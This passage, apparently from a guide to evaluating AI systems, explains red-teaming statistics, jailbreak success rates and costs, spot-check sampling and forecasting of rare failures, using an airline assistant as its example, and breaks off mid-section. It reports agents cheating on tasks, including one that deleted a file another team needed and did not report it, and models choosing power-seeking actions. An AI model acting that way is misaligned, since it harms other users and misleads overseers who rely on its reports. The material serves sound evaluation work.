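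*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a similar set of measures for automated searches. It reports how many distinct confirmed failures a search finds per unit of time, how many categories of threat it covers, how severe the failures are, how often they recur, how new they are, and how many turn out to be false alarms when experts check a sample. A search that produced 1,000 versions of the compassion voucher would score badly on most of these measures, despite its high count of failures.

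Once the airline has fixed a failure, it adds the case to the regression set. It still doesn't know how common the failure was among passengers. To estimate this for the shared bookings, it can search its logs for conversations in which one of two passengers missed a flight, and grade the replies.

### More attempts, more successes

A tester who keeps trying will eventually make the assistant fail. The chance of this happening at least once in k attempts is pass@k, with the assistant's failures counted as successes. If attempts are independent and each has a 1% chance of success, that chance is 63% in 100 attempts and 98% in 392. A success rate is therefore of little use without the number of attempts.

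The relevant number of attempts depends on the failure. An honest passenger with a shared booking asks once, so the airline cares about the failure rate for one attempt. Someone who wants an undeserved refund can open a hundred chats and needs only one of them to go wrong. The airline could make this harder by limiting the number of chats per booking, but that wouldn't help the honest passenger.

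These figures also depend on every goal being equally hard. Suppose the testers have 100 goals, each a refund on a different non-refundable ticket, and the average chance of success per attempt is 1%. If every goal has a 1% chance, the testers will achieve about 63 of them by making 100 attempts at each. If ten goals have a 10% chance and the other 90 have none, the average is still 1%, but the testers will achieve only ten with the same number of attempts.

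Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use this spread to predict what happens after many attempts. They assume that the chances for different goals follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of goals that still hold out after N attempts then shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α), where α is a number fitted to the data. It is small when many goals hardly ever give way. Anyone who has measured the share after n attempts can extend it to a larger number:

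share holding after N ≈ share holding after n × (n/N)^α

If 60% of goals hold after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, about 24% would hold after 1,000. In experiments by Feng and colleagues, predictions for 1,000 attempts based on data from 100 were off by about 1.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler method. The fitted numbers apply only to one set of goals, one kind of attack, one model and one judge, so changing any of them requires a new fit.

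The ranking of two attack methods can also reverse as attempts increase. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method succeeded less often than another on a single attempt but had overtaken it by 15 attempts. Similarly, an airline that compared two assistants at one attempt each could pick the one that is easier to defraud over repeated attempts.

Test sets contain hundreds or thousands of queries, but deployed models answer billions a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) therefore uses a small test to forecast whether a failure will appear among far more inputs.

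### How hard models are to break

Current public figures state the effort in different ways. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which opened on December 1, 2026, reports the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards against helping with chemical or biological weapons. It also reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks that involve no attacker. Lower is better throughout:

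| Model | Chemical: broken in one attempt | Biological: broken in one attempt | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a 1.4% success rate per attempt would give an attacker a 76% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and a 5.7% rate would give a 99.7% chance. The real chances would be lower if some requests almost never succeed, and could be higher if attackers learn from their failures. Either way, the fourfold difference between Astra and Neon on a single attempt would matter much less against an attacker who keeps trying.

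Cheating is closer to what the airline worries about. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. An airline's agent that had to clear a queue of refund requests could similarly close them without paying.

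The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and runs each variant five times. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The 95% interval for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. The difference between 4% and 60% is too large to be due to chance, but a difference between 4% and 7% could be, so anyone choosing between two models that close would need to run their own test. Because the scenarios offer an opportunity to cheat, these rates don't apply to everyday work.

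Cheating that nobody detects isn't counted either. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language model to look for cheating in its tests and checked the model's detection against examples that people had found. AISI treats the rates of cheating it measured this way as lower bounds, since the model may have missed some cases.

The results of red-teaming also depend on who does the testing. Gray Swan reports that in competitions on 26 models, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8% of the messages broke a model. Only 1,179 of the people broke one at all. A company that hired three testers at random from this group would have about a 40% chance of getting three who had never broken a model, and might conclude that its own model was safe. These totals count each message as an attempt, while the tracker's weapons benchmarks include attacks that take several messages, so the 2.8%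 isn't comparable with the percentages in the table.

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, measures effort in money. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published in July, describes an automated toolkit that sent several hundred thousand prompts to four leading models of the time under identical conditions. The researchers looked for a "universal jailbreak", which they define as an attack that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as cyberattacks. They then estimated what it would cost someone with their toolkit to find one:

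| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all domains, $24 for cyberattacks alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably over $14,000 |

The cost of an attack is easier to use than a success rate because a buyer can compare it with what an attacker would gain. For example, a $14,000 attack wouldn't be worth making for a $300 refund. However, FAR.AI assumed an attacker who makes little effort, and for some models, expert knowledge multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by about ten. FAR.AI also held back some attacks, and it doesn't treat a model as secure just because its toolkit failed to break it.

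Time is often the scarcest part of the effort. According to Axios, some outside testers now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release. Finding no serious problems is weaker evidence after three days than after three weeks, but readers can't tell the difference unless the report says how long the testing took. The airline should therefore report its 300 hours alongside its findings, even if only its own managers will read them.

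### When the search stops finding anything new

Suppose the airline's 200 failures fall into 40 kinds. The testers found 22 kinds in their first 100 hours, 12 more in the next 100 and 6 more in the last 100. They are finding new kinds more slowly, but how many remain?

I. J. Good and Alan Turing worked on a similar problem while breaking German naval codes in the Second World War. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* explains that they wanted the probability of an event that had never occurred. People who practice fuzzing, the automated testing of software with large numbers of generated inputs, face the airline's problem every day.

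The *Good-Turing estimate* uses the number of kinds that appeared exactly once to estimate the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind. Suppose 18 of the 40 kinds appeared once. Then 18 of the 200 failures in the log, or 9%, are of a kind that doesn't appear among the other 199. The next failure should have about the same chance of being of a new kind. Since the testers made 4,000 attempts to find 200 failures, about 18 in 4,000 further attempts, or 0.45%, would reveal a new kind.

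Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, takes this further with methods that ecologists use to estimate how many species live in a forest. If f₁ kinds appeared once and f₂ appeared twice, the number still undiscovered is roughly

f₁² / (2 × f₂)

With 18 kinds seen once and nine seen twice, the first formula gives 18²/(2 × 9) = 18 undiscovered kinds. A second formula predicts that another 200 findings would include about 11 of them, after which about 3% of findings would be new. The airline can weigh those expected discoveries against the price of another 300 hours of testing.

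These estimates are rough. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a bound on the error of the Good-Turing estimate that holds for any set of kinds, however common each is. At 95% confidence, the bound for 200 findings is 36 percentage points in either direction, which is too wide to be useful here. For 20,000 findings it is 3.6 points. The estimate is usually closer than this worst case, but "about 9%" still needs a wide margin of error.

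The estimate also depends on how finely the airline divides failures into kinds. If it separates wrong deadlines by route and ticket type instead of counting them as one kind, more kinds will have appeared only once, and the estimate goes up although the assistant is the same. The estimate also leaves out failures that the testers didn't recognise. If none of the 12 knew that a fare rule had changed in March, they would have passed every reply that used the old one.

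When a search finds no failures, no kind of failure has been seen exactly once, so the estimate is zero and a different approach is needed. Böhme classifies everything the program does, correct or not. The airline could define a kind as a combination of the fare rule the assistant applied and the action it took. Suppose 4,000 attempts produced no failures and 60 combinations appeared exactly once. Then about 60/4,000, or 1.5%, of further attempts would produce behaviour the testers haven't seen. As long as failures aren't grouped with correct behaviour, the first failure would be a new kind, so the estimated chance that the next attempt finds one is at most 1.5%.

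All of this assumes random search, in which every attempt comes from the same distribution and doesn't depend on earlier ones. Red-team testers instead learn from their earlier attempts. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) studies software testing tools that build new inputs from earlier ones that gave interesting results. The chance of finding a particular error rises as such a tool learns, and standard estimates based on its past results substantially understate the remaining risk. An engineer who trusted those estimates might stop too early, when reaching the accepted level of risk would take a campaign orders of magnitude longer.

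Testers' habits can distort the estimate in either direction. If one tester discovers the compassion voucher and the others spend a day producing variations, the log fills with one kind of failure, the share of kinds seen once falls, and the search looks more complete than it is. An attacking model that keeps repeating what works has the same effect. If the airline instead pays a bonus only for new kinds, testers will stop logging repeats, and the estimate will be too high.

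The airline could keep part of the search random. A program would pick a ticket type, an event and a passenger's manner at random from lists fixed in advance, and an automated auditor would hold the conversation. The Good-Turing estimate would then be valid for conversations generated this way. It would not cover situations that the lists leave out, and the mix of problems among real passengers would differ from the program's random mix.

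Researchers have applied the estimate to language models for other purposes. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses a smoothed version to estimate how much a model knows beyond what appears in its answers, such as how many theorems it knows. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* uses it in a mathematical analysis of why models state false facts. Neither applies it to red-team findings, where the testers' learning would interfere with the estimate.

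A simpler check is to see how many known faults the testers find. The airline can plant ten faults in a copy of the assistant, such as a 12-hour deadline in its instructions instead of the correct 24 hours, without telling the testers. If they find eight, they would probably find most real faults of that sort too. A report of "no serious failures" shouldn't reassure anyone if they find only two. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so a good result is less informative than a bad one.

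### Whether red-team results can be compared

Critics argue that "red-teaming" describes no particular procedure. A company can truthfully use the word for two employees testing a model for an afternoon or for a competition with 4,508 entrants and 5.7 million messages. Chouldechova and colleagues use it to cover adversarial testing, jailbreaking and related approaches. They find that it is often unclear how published studies' success rates were calculated, even from the accompanying code.

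They mainly object to how attack methods are compared. In one study they examine, a new method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and an established one on 31%. But the new method got 392 responses to each request and counted as successful if any of them was harmful, while the old one got a single response. They compare this with a medical trial that measures survival after two years for one drug and after three years for the other. In their own test, they simply repeated each request 50 times to an old model, Llama 2 7B, and eventually got a harmful answer to 83% of the requests. In another study, the best of 17 specialised methods reached 88% on that model with about 50 attempts, and many of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so these figures aren't strictly comparable either, but much of the specialised methods' success probably came from making many attempts.

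Red-teaming can overcount failures when the test requests aren't actually harmful. A widely cited set of 160 "harmful" requests includes one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's usage policy and found that answering would clearly violate it in only one case. Seven were borderline and two were harmless. A model that helpfully answered all ten would look very unsafe. The airline would make the same mistake if it counted every refund that testers obtained by arguing as a failure, even when the passenger was owed the money.

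A judge that errs differently on different systems also distorts comparisons of attack success rates. In a worked example, exactly half of the attacks on each of two systems succeed, but a judge that is 80% accurate on both reports success rates of 60% and 46%.

One counterargument is that most of this doesn't affect red-teaming as a search for failures. Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge this, saying that their argument is about success rates that people compare and that many exercises never produce one. The finding about shared bookings is useful to the airline even if no one can define red-teaming, because it requires only that the model's reply breaks a criterion in a conversation that a passenger could have.

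Another reply is that people can make the comparisons fair. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend stating exactly what the success rate is meant to measure, comparing only rates that measure the same thing, checking that the requests are harmful, and reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each model and each attack method. FAR.AI follows part of this advice by using the same attacks, conditions and threshold for all four models. A difference between $58 and more than $14,000 is also too large to result from a slightly biased judge.

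But a fair comparison limits the testers' freedom. If the airline wants to know whether the new version of its assistant is harder to defraud than the old one, it has to send both the same messages, the same number of times, and mark the replies in the same way, which makes the test a challenge set. The comparison may also be unfair to the old version, because testers developed those messages by finding out what worked on it, and nobody has yet spent 300 hours looking for the new version's own weaknesses. The airline therefore needs to give its testers time with the new version as well, and to expect that their findings won't be directly comparable with last year's results.

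## Spot checks of real outputs and the failures too rare for them

Once passengers are using the new assistant, the airline can check real conversations instead of guessing what people will ask. Staff can use these spot checks to estimate how often the assistant fails, but only if they choose the conversations at random. Even then, a sample of a few hundred will probably miss a failure that happens once a week.

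### Why the sample has to be random

To draw a random sample, a program numbers yesterday's 10,000 conversations and picks 300 of the numbers at random. Every conversation has the same chance of selection, whatever the passenger asked and however the assistant replied. On average, then, the share of failures in the sample equals the share in all 10,000, and the usual confidence intervals apply.

The sample has to include conversations that passengers abandoned and ones that lasted an hour. *CARE* (2026), which describes a way to improve customer-service agents using their past conversations, leaves over-length conversations out of its pool. That is reasonable for choosing training data, but a spot check that did the same would miss the passengers who had to argue. Staff should also read whole conversations because, as *CARE* points out, the same reply can be right or wrong depending on what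 has already happened in the customer's case. For example, "Your return flight is safe" is correct if the passenger has already asked to keep that flight.

A manager who scrolls through the log and opens whatever looks odd will find failures, but won't know how many ordinary-looking ones she skipped. Reading only the first conversations in a file is a less obvious mistake. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), one researcher checked a judge model's labels by marking the first rows of each sample instead of drawing rows at random. In one sample, five of the seven genuine cases were in the first 22 rows, which suggested a rate of 23%, compared with 8.1% in the full sample. The airline could make the same mistake by reading the first 300 conversations after midnight, when many passengers are writing about cancelled evening flights.

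Complaints are an even worse guide to the failure rate. A passenger who was wrongly denied a refund may complain that day, but one who was wrongly told that his return flight is safe won't find out until he gets to the airport, and one who received too much money may never mention it. Other passengers complain about correct answers that they don't like.

Suppose 185 of the day's 10,000 conversations are failures. If 10% of the passengers in those conversations and 1% of the rest complain, the airline receives about 117 complaints, 18 or 19 of them about real failures. If the airline makes the complaint button bigger, complaints may double even though the assistant hasn't changed.

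*CARE* treats low satisfaction, long chats and requests for a human as weak signs that don't confirm a defect. Similarly, *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that regulatory guidance on drug safety advises against using spontaneous reports to estimate how common a side effect is. Complaints are still worth reading because, like red-teaming, they can reveal unexpected kinds of failure.

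### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the airline has fixed most of what its testers found, and staff now mark 300 random conversations without finding a failure. If the true failure rate is p, one conversation is clean with probability 1 − p, and n independent conversations are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance:

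(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 300 clean conversations, the limit on the failure rate is 1%, or up to 100 failures a day at 10,000 conversations a day. But the assistant has probably improved, since at the old failure rate of 1.85%, 300 conversations would have had only a 0.4% chance of all being clean.

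| Clean conversations | 95% upper limit | Failures a day that this still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

To show that the assistant probably fails no more than once a day, staff would have to read as many conversations as the airline receives in three days.

The failure rate could be far below the limit, so the limit is not an estimate of it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that when drug companies use the rule to classify side effects never observed in their trials, the rule can make those side effects look more common than they are.

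For 50 clean cases, the rule gives an upper limit of 6%, whereas the Wilson interval gave 7.1%. They differ because the rule puts the whole 5% risk of error at the upper end, while an ordinary 95% interval leaves 2.5% at each end. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a formula that works at other confidence levels. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. With one failure in the sample, the 95% limit is about 4.7/n, so a single failure in 300 conversations raises the limit from 1% to 1.6%.

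### Looking harder at some conversations

Suppose 2% of conversations are about tickets bought through a travel agent. A random sample of 300 will contain about six. If all six are clean, the exact formula gives an upper limit of 39% on the error rate for these conversations (the 3/n shortcut is too rough for samples under about 30). An assistant that got one in five of them wrong would pass all six about a quarter of the time.

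*Stratified sampling* solves this by drawing separately from each group. The airline sorts the conversations using something it knows before anyone reads them, such as how the passenger bought the ticket. It then draws as many as it likes from each group and, as with the evaluation set, weights the results by how common each group is:

| Ticket bought | Conversations that day | Reviewed | Failures found | Each reviewed conversation represents | Estimated failures |
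|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through an agent | 200 | 100 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| Directly | 9,800 | 200 | 1 | 49 | 49 |
| All | 10,000 | 300 | 9 | | 65 |

The estimated overall failure rate is 0.65%. The airline also learns that the assistant fails on about 8% of agents' tickets, with a 95% interval from 4% to 15%. But the overall estimate is slightly less precise than one from a simple random sample, because only 200 reviews went to the conversations that make up 98% of the traffic.

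A warning signal can also define the groups. A program might flag conversations in which the passenger repeats a question or the reply mentions a missed flight but no deadline. Suppose it flags 500 conversations, including 150 of the day's 185 failures. Staff review 100 flagged conversations and 200 others. If they find 30 failures among the flagged ones and one among the others, the estimate is 30 × 5 + 1 × 47.5, or about 198 failures.

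With a signal this good, the margin of error is about 0.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for a simple random sample of the same size. Staff would have to read about 830 randomly chosen conversations to get the same margin of error. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system that uses the same principle to make daily estimates of how much of a platform's content breaks its rules. A model helps choose the sample, and a language model labels it.

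Staff have to keep reviewing unflagged conversations because no signal catches everything. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* reports a small check for cases its detectors had missed, which found mistreatment in four conversations, or 13.8% of those checked.

Weighted sampling saves the most work when nearly all failures come from a few recognisable inputs. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) shows this with school mathematics problems written as templates, each with about 100,000 versions. On a problem about how many of a juggler's golf balls are blue, about 82% of failures by OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b came from versions in which the blue fraction was 2/7.

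The method starts by running randomly chosen versions. It then raises the chance of drawing any number or name that appears in the failures, runs more versions, and repeats. Finally, it divides each failure's weight by how many times more often the new scheme draws that version than random choice would, so a failure on a version drawn ten times as often counts a tenth as much.

At best, this method needed 156 times fewer runs than random testing to reach the same precision. It also separated models that would score about the same on an ordinary test. On one template, gpt-oss-20b failed 0.025% of the time and another small model 0.061%. A failure means that the most common of 16 answers was wrong, so these figures leave out most one-off errors.

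The airline can't choose which passengers write to it, but it could use this method on test cases that a program generates, such as the missed-flight case with different departure times. The method still needs some failures to learn from, and Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and template that produced too few.

### Stopping early

Staff often know the result of a spot check before they finish reading the sample. If an airline has decided that three failures in 300 conversations will trigger an investigation, its staff can stop reading at the third failure, because the remaining conversations can't change the decision.

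In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a test that can end early with either conclusion. Suppose the airline is content with a failure rate of 1% and wants to act if the rate is 3%. Staff start with the number 1 and multiply it by 3 for each failure, because failures are three times as likely at the higher rate, and by 0.97/0.99 for each conversation without one. If the number goes above 19, they stop and act. If it falls below 1/19, they stop and leave the assistant alone. The chance of acting when the rate is 1% is then about 5%, and so is the chance of leaving the assistant alone when the rate is 3%.

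With no failures, staff can stop after 145 conversations, and each failure adds about 54 more. Three failures in the first 20 conversations are enough to raise the alarm. On average, staff read about 290 conversations if the true failure rate is 1% and 200 if it is 3%. A fixed-size test with the same error rates needs about 500.

Reviewers have to decide in advance when to stop checking. Suppose the true failure rate is 1% and the airline reviews 300 conversations every week until one week is clean, then announces that the rate is probably below 1%. Each week has a 5% chance of being clean, so the airline has a 64% chance of making this false announcement within 20 weeks. Stopping just after a run of failures can also make the failure rate look too high. Three failures in 20 conversations are reason for alarm, but they don't show that the assistant fails 15% of the time.

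### Reviewing real traffic, and what reviewers miss

In *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), the UK's Government Digital Service reports how it reviewed GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot that answers questions about tax, benefits and visas from official guidance. In the first pilot, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions, and the team scored 419 conversations and 1,084 question-and-answer pairs by hand. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in four weeks, and the team reviewed the answers to 1,338 questions within the chatbot's scope. An answer counts as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published guidance. Accuracy has risen from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%.

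The Government Digital Service doesn't say how the team chose what to review, so an outsider can't tell how well the 90% accuracy figure describes ordinary use. A random sample of 1,338 answers would have measured a rate of 90% to within about 1.6 points. GOV.UK Chat also answers only 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% covers just the questions it answers, about 79% of in-scope questions get an accurate answer.

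*Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) adds that experts analyse the conversation logs and live monitoring flags possible problems for people to look at. Flagged conversations alone can't give a failure rate. DSIT, the government's technology department, describes "human review" in the tool's official record as users checking the source pages themselves. The user is therefore probably the only reviewer of most answers.

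AI developers review far more conversations, but they use judge models to do it. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) compares test results with failure rates that OpenAI estimated from at least about 200,000 real conversations per model. The paper also uses the reasoning behind the rule of three, by which a failure with a true rate of about 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 samples.

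People can then check a sample of the judge's marks. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a study of customer service at Alibaba, used a language model to label chats and had people label a random 500 for each measure. The researchers first calculated how many chats they needed for a margin of error of five percentage points. That margin is fine for a label that applies to half the chats, but it would be little use to an airline trying to measure a 1% failure rate.

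How reassuring a clean sample is depends on how thoroughly the reviewers checked it. When a drug trial reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. A language model's errors can be harder to notice than side effects, which tend to bother the patient, because a wrong reply can be as fluent and polite as a correct one.

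The evidence that skilled people miss such errors is mostly indirect. The management consultants who did worse with AI in the 2023 experiment probably accepted plausible wrong advice in many cases. The two careful audits of τ-bench's airline tasks each found four or five faulty tasks that the other had passed. Neither the experiment nor the audits tested people doing spot checks, so the airline should measure how many errors its own reviewers miss.

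Having two people mark the same replies makes it possible to estimate how many failures both missed. In the earlier example, one marker failed six replies, the other failed seven, and four were on both lists. The second marker therefore caught two thirds of the first one's failures. If the second marker also caught about two thirds of all the failures, there are ten or eleven in total. Together the markers found nine, so they probably both missed one or two. The true number is likely to be higher, because an error that looks right to one person tends to look right to the other.

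The airline can also add known errors to the conversations its staff check, much as it planted faults for its red-team testers. Suppose it plants 20 replies that leave out a deadline and staff catch 15, or 75%. Finding no failures in 300 real conversations then shows only that the rate of failures that staff would notice is below 1%. The limit on all failures is 1% / 0.75 = 1.33%, or 133 a day. With only 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could be as low as 53%, which would raise the limit to almost 1.9%.

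Reviewers would probably catch more if they looked up what the passenger was entitled to before reading the reply. The airline can also check later what happened, such as whether passengers who missed an outbound flight could board the return one.

### Forecasting failures that no sample contains

Suppose that once in 100,000 conversations the assistant reveals another passenger's booking. This would happen about every ten days, but staff who read 300 conversations a day would see a case only about once a year on average. The airline would like to know about such a failure before it happens.

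In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (February 2025), Erik Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, describe a way to forecast failures too rare for spot checks to catch reliably. It relies on differences in risk that a single clean reply hides. One message might have a one in a million chance of producing a bad reply and another a one in a thousand chance, yet both will probably look fine when a tester sends them once. A message's *elicitation probability* is the chance that a randomly drawn reply from the model shows the behaviour in question.

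The method has five steps:

1. Collect a set of m test messages from the same source as the messages in real use.
2. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each one. A tester can draw many replies and count, or, with access to the model's token probabilities, calculate the chance of a particular bad reply directly.
3. Turn each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
4. Take the ten highest scores. For each, note the share S of test messages that score at least as high, and fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b.
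5. Extend the line. In real use, the riskiest of n messages is roughly the one that scores higher than all but a share 1/n. Setting S = 1/n gives its score, and reversing step 3 gives its elicitation probability:

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n)))

(The paper prints the first formula with the sign of b reversed, but its own derivation gives this version.)

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. For many distributions, once a threshold is high enough, the logarithm of the share of values above it falls roughly in a straight line as the threshold rises. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores behave this way.

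Suppose the airline tests 1,000 messages for the leaked booking, and the ten highest scores give a = −8.0 and b = −22.4. For 100,000 messages, ln n is 11.5, so the score is −(11.5 − 22.4)/(−8.0) = −1.36 and the elicitation probability is about 2%:

| Number of messages | Elicitation probability of the riskiest one | |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | within the test |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | within the test |
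| 10,000 (one day) | 0.6% | forecast |
| 100,000 (ten days) | 2% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 (100 days) | 5% | forecast |

The many less risky messages matter too. If the same line also fit them, there would be about an even chance of at least one leak in ten days, although no single message had more than about a 2% chance of causing one. Sending each of the 1,000 test messages once would have had less than a 1% chance of revealing the problem.

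### How well the forecasts worked

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using a language model to write 100,000 requests on each of 19 topics. They made forecasts from small subsets and compared them with the riskiest request in much larger ones. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models from which Anthropic had trained them, all now long out of date.

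Of the forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true probability, compared with 72% across all the sizes tested. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, which is the more dangerous error because it makes a model look safer than it is. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

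The forecasts that missed were often far off. The average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Since 72% of the forecasts were off by at most one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 3,000. Many of these probabilities were so small that even a large factor made little practical difference, and the average absolute error was under two percentage points.

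As a shortcut, most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence. A program can calculate this in a single pass, but a model could give the same information in many other words. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers drew 100 to 500 replies to each of 10,000 requests and counted those with useful content. The forecast correctly predicted 75% of the cases in which no test request had an elicitation probability above 50% but one in the larger set did.

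They also forecast how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose a misaligned action, such as seeking power, in multiple-choice questions. The messages were ordinary developer instructions rather than attacks. The forecasts of the highest probability were off by about five percentage points on average.

To measure a probability of one in a thousand reasonably well by repeated sampling, the airline would need about 10,000 replies to each message, or ten million replies for 1,000 messages. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of replies needed with the same kind of weighting that the airline used for flagged conversations. They alter the model's internal activity so that it misbehaves more often, sample replies from this version, and weight each reply by how likely the original model was to write it. This method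 needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies than counting, and 500 were enough to measure a probability of around one in 10,000.

The researchers also show that a single reply can be misleading. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most likely next token, it answered only 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, the model gave a harmful answer to 74% of the requests at least once. Harmless-looking rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so the airline would need to test several wordings of each message. The method requires the model's weights, which an airline that rents a model from a supplier doesn't have.

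An airline without access to the model's weights could still choose more carefully which prompts to run again. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) presents a way to do this using the results of a few initial runs and similarities between prompts. The method helps find failures that the first runs missed, but it doesn't estimate how common they are.

### When use does not resemble the test

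The forecast extends a test's results to a larger number of messages, and Jones and colleagues state that it relies on the kinds of message staying the same. They didn't test what happens when the kinds change, but they note that attackers may adapt to the model and that people may start using it for new purposes.

The forecast can fail even when the test messages are a random sample from real use. Suppose one message in 5,000 comes from a passenger who shares a booking with a stranger, and only these messages are likely to cause a leak. A test set of 1,000 has an 82% chance of containing none, while ten days of traffic contain about 20. If the test set contains none, its ten highest scores all come from other messages, and the line does not predict the leak.

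Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, took messages marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, a forecast from 250 messages to 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60.

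That is a much shorter extrapolation than from 900 to 90,000. The requests in the earlier tests may have been easier to forecast because a language model wrote all those on a topic from the same instructions, whereas real users send many different kinds of message. Even when the test set contains every kind of message, the forecast will be too low if the highest scores rise faster than a straight line.

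Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its scores do follow the line. In their two main experiments, both artificial, this reduced the squared error of the forecast by factors of 14 to 60. The language models they trained had at most 8 billion parameters. They warn that training a model to lower a risk score can make the score a worse measure of risk, because the model may learn to misbehave in ways that the score doesn't detect.

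Another approach avoids extrapolation by reaching the rare event in stages. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, start with random prompts and keep those with the worst results. They generate similar prompts whose results are at least as bad, keep the worst of those, and repeat. If one prompt in ten passes each stage, four stages reach a one-in-10,000 event, and each stage needs only enough prompts to measure a one-in-ten chance. With as few as 200 prompts, they estimated how often models produce extremely long replies. The method doesn't require access to the weights, and they tried it on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ten open models.

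The stages require prompts that a program can vary in small steps, so Eshra and colleagues build each prompt from tokens chosen by a mathematical rule. These prompts don't resemble what people type, so they present their probabilities as a way to compare models under the same conditions, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

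## Replaying real conversations to predict failure rates before release

When the airline wants to replace the model behind the assistant, it can test the new model on months of real conversations with the old one instead of waiting for spot checks after release. It can cut each conversation off just before one of the assistant's replies, have the new model write that reply, and mark the result without any passenger seeing it.

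OpenAI calls this *deployment simulation*. In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, reported how well it had predicted the behaviour of models in the GPT-5 series. It has five steps:

1. Sample past conversations. A program picks users' messages at random from recent traffic, keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes the rest.
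2. Have the new model write the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to real use.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of failure, using an automated auditor.
4. Freeze the measures and predict. For each kind of failure, the team settles the judge model's instructions and counts how many replies fail. That share is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same judge on the new model's real replies and compare.

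The test inputs come from real use, so they are representative as long as that use doesn't change. The fifth step also shows the airline how much to trust its next forecast.

The new model writes only one reply in each replay, and the old model wrote the assistant's earlier ones. If the new model would have asked a passenger for his departure time two messages sooner, the replay can't show how the conversation would have gone. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments and saw no meaningful improvement. The forecast is also a rate per reply, so the share of conversations with at least one failure will be higher.

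### What OpenAI predicted and what happened

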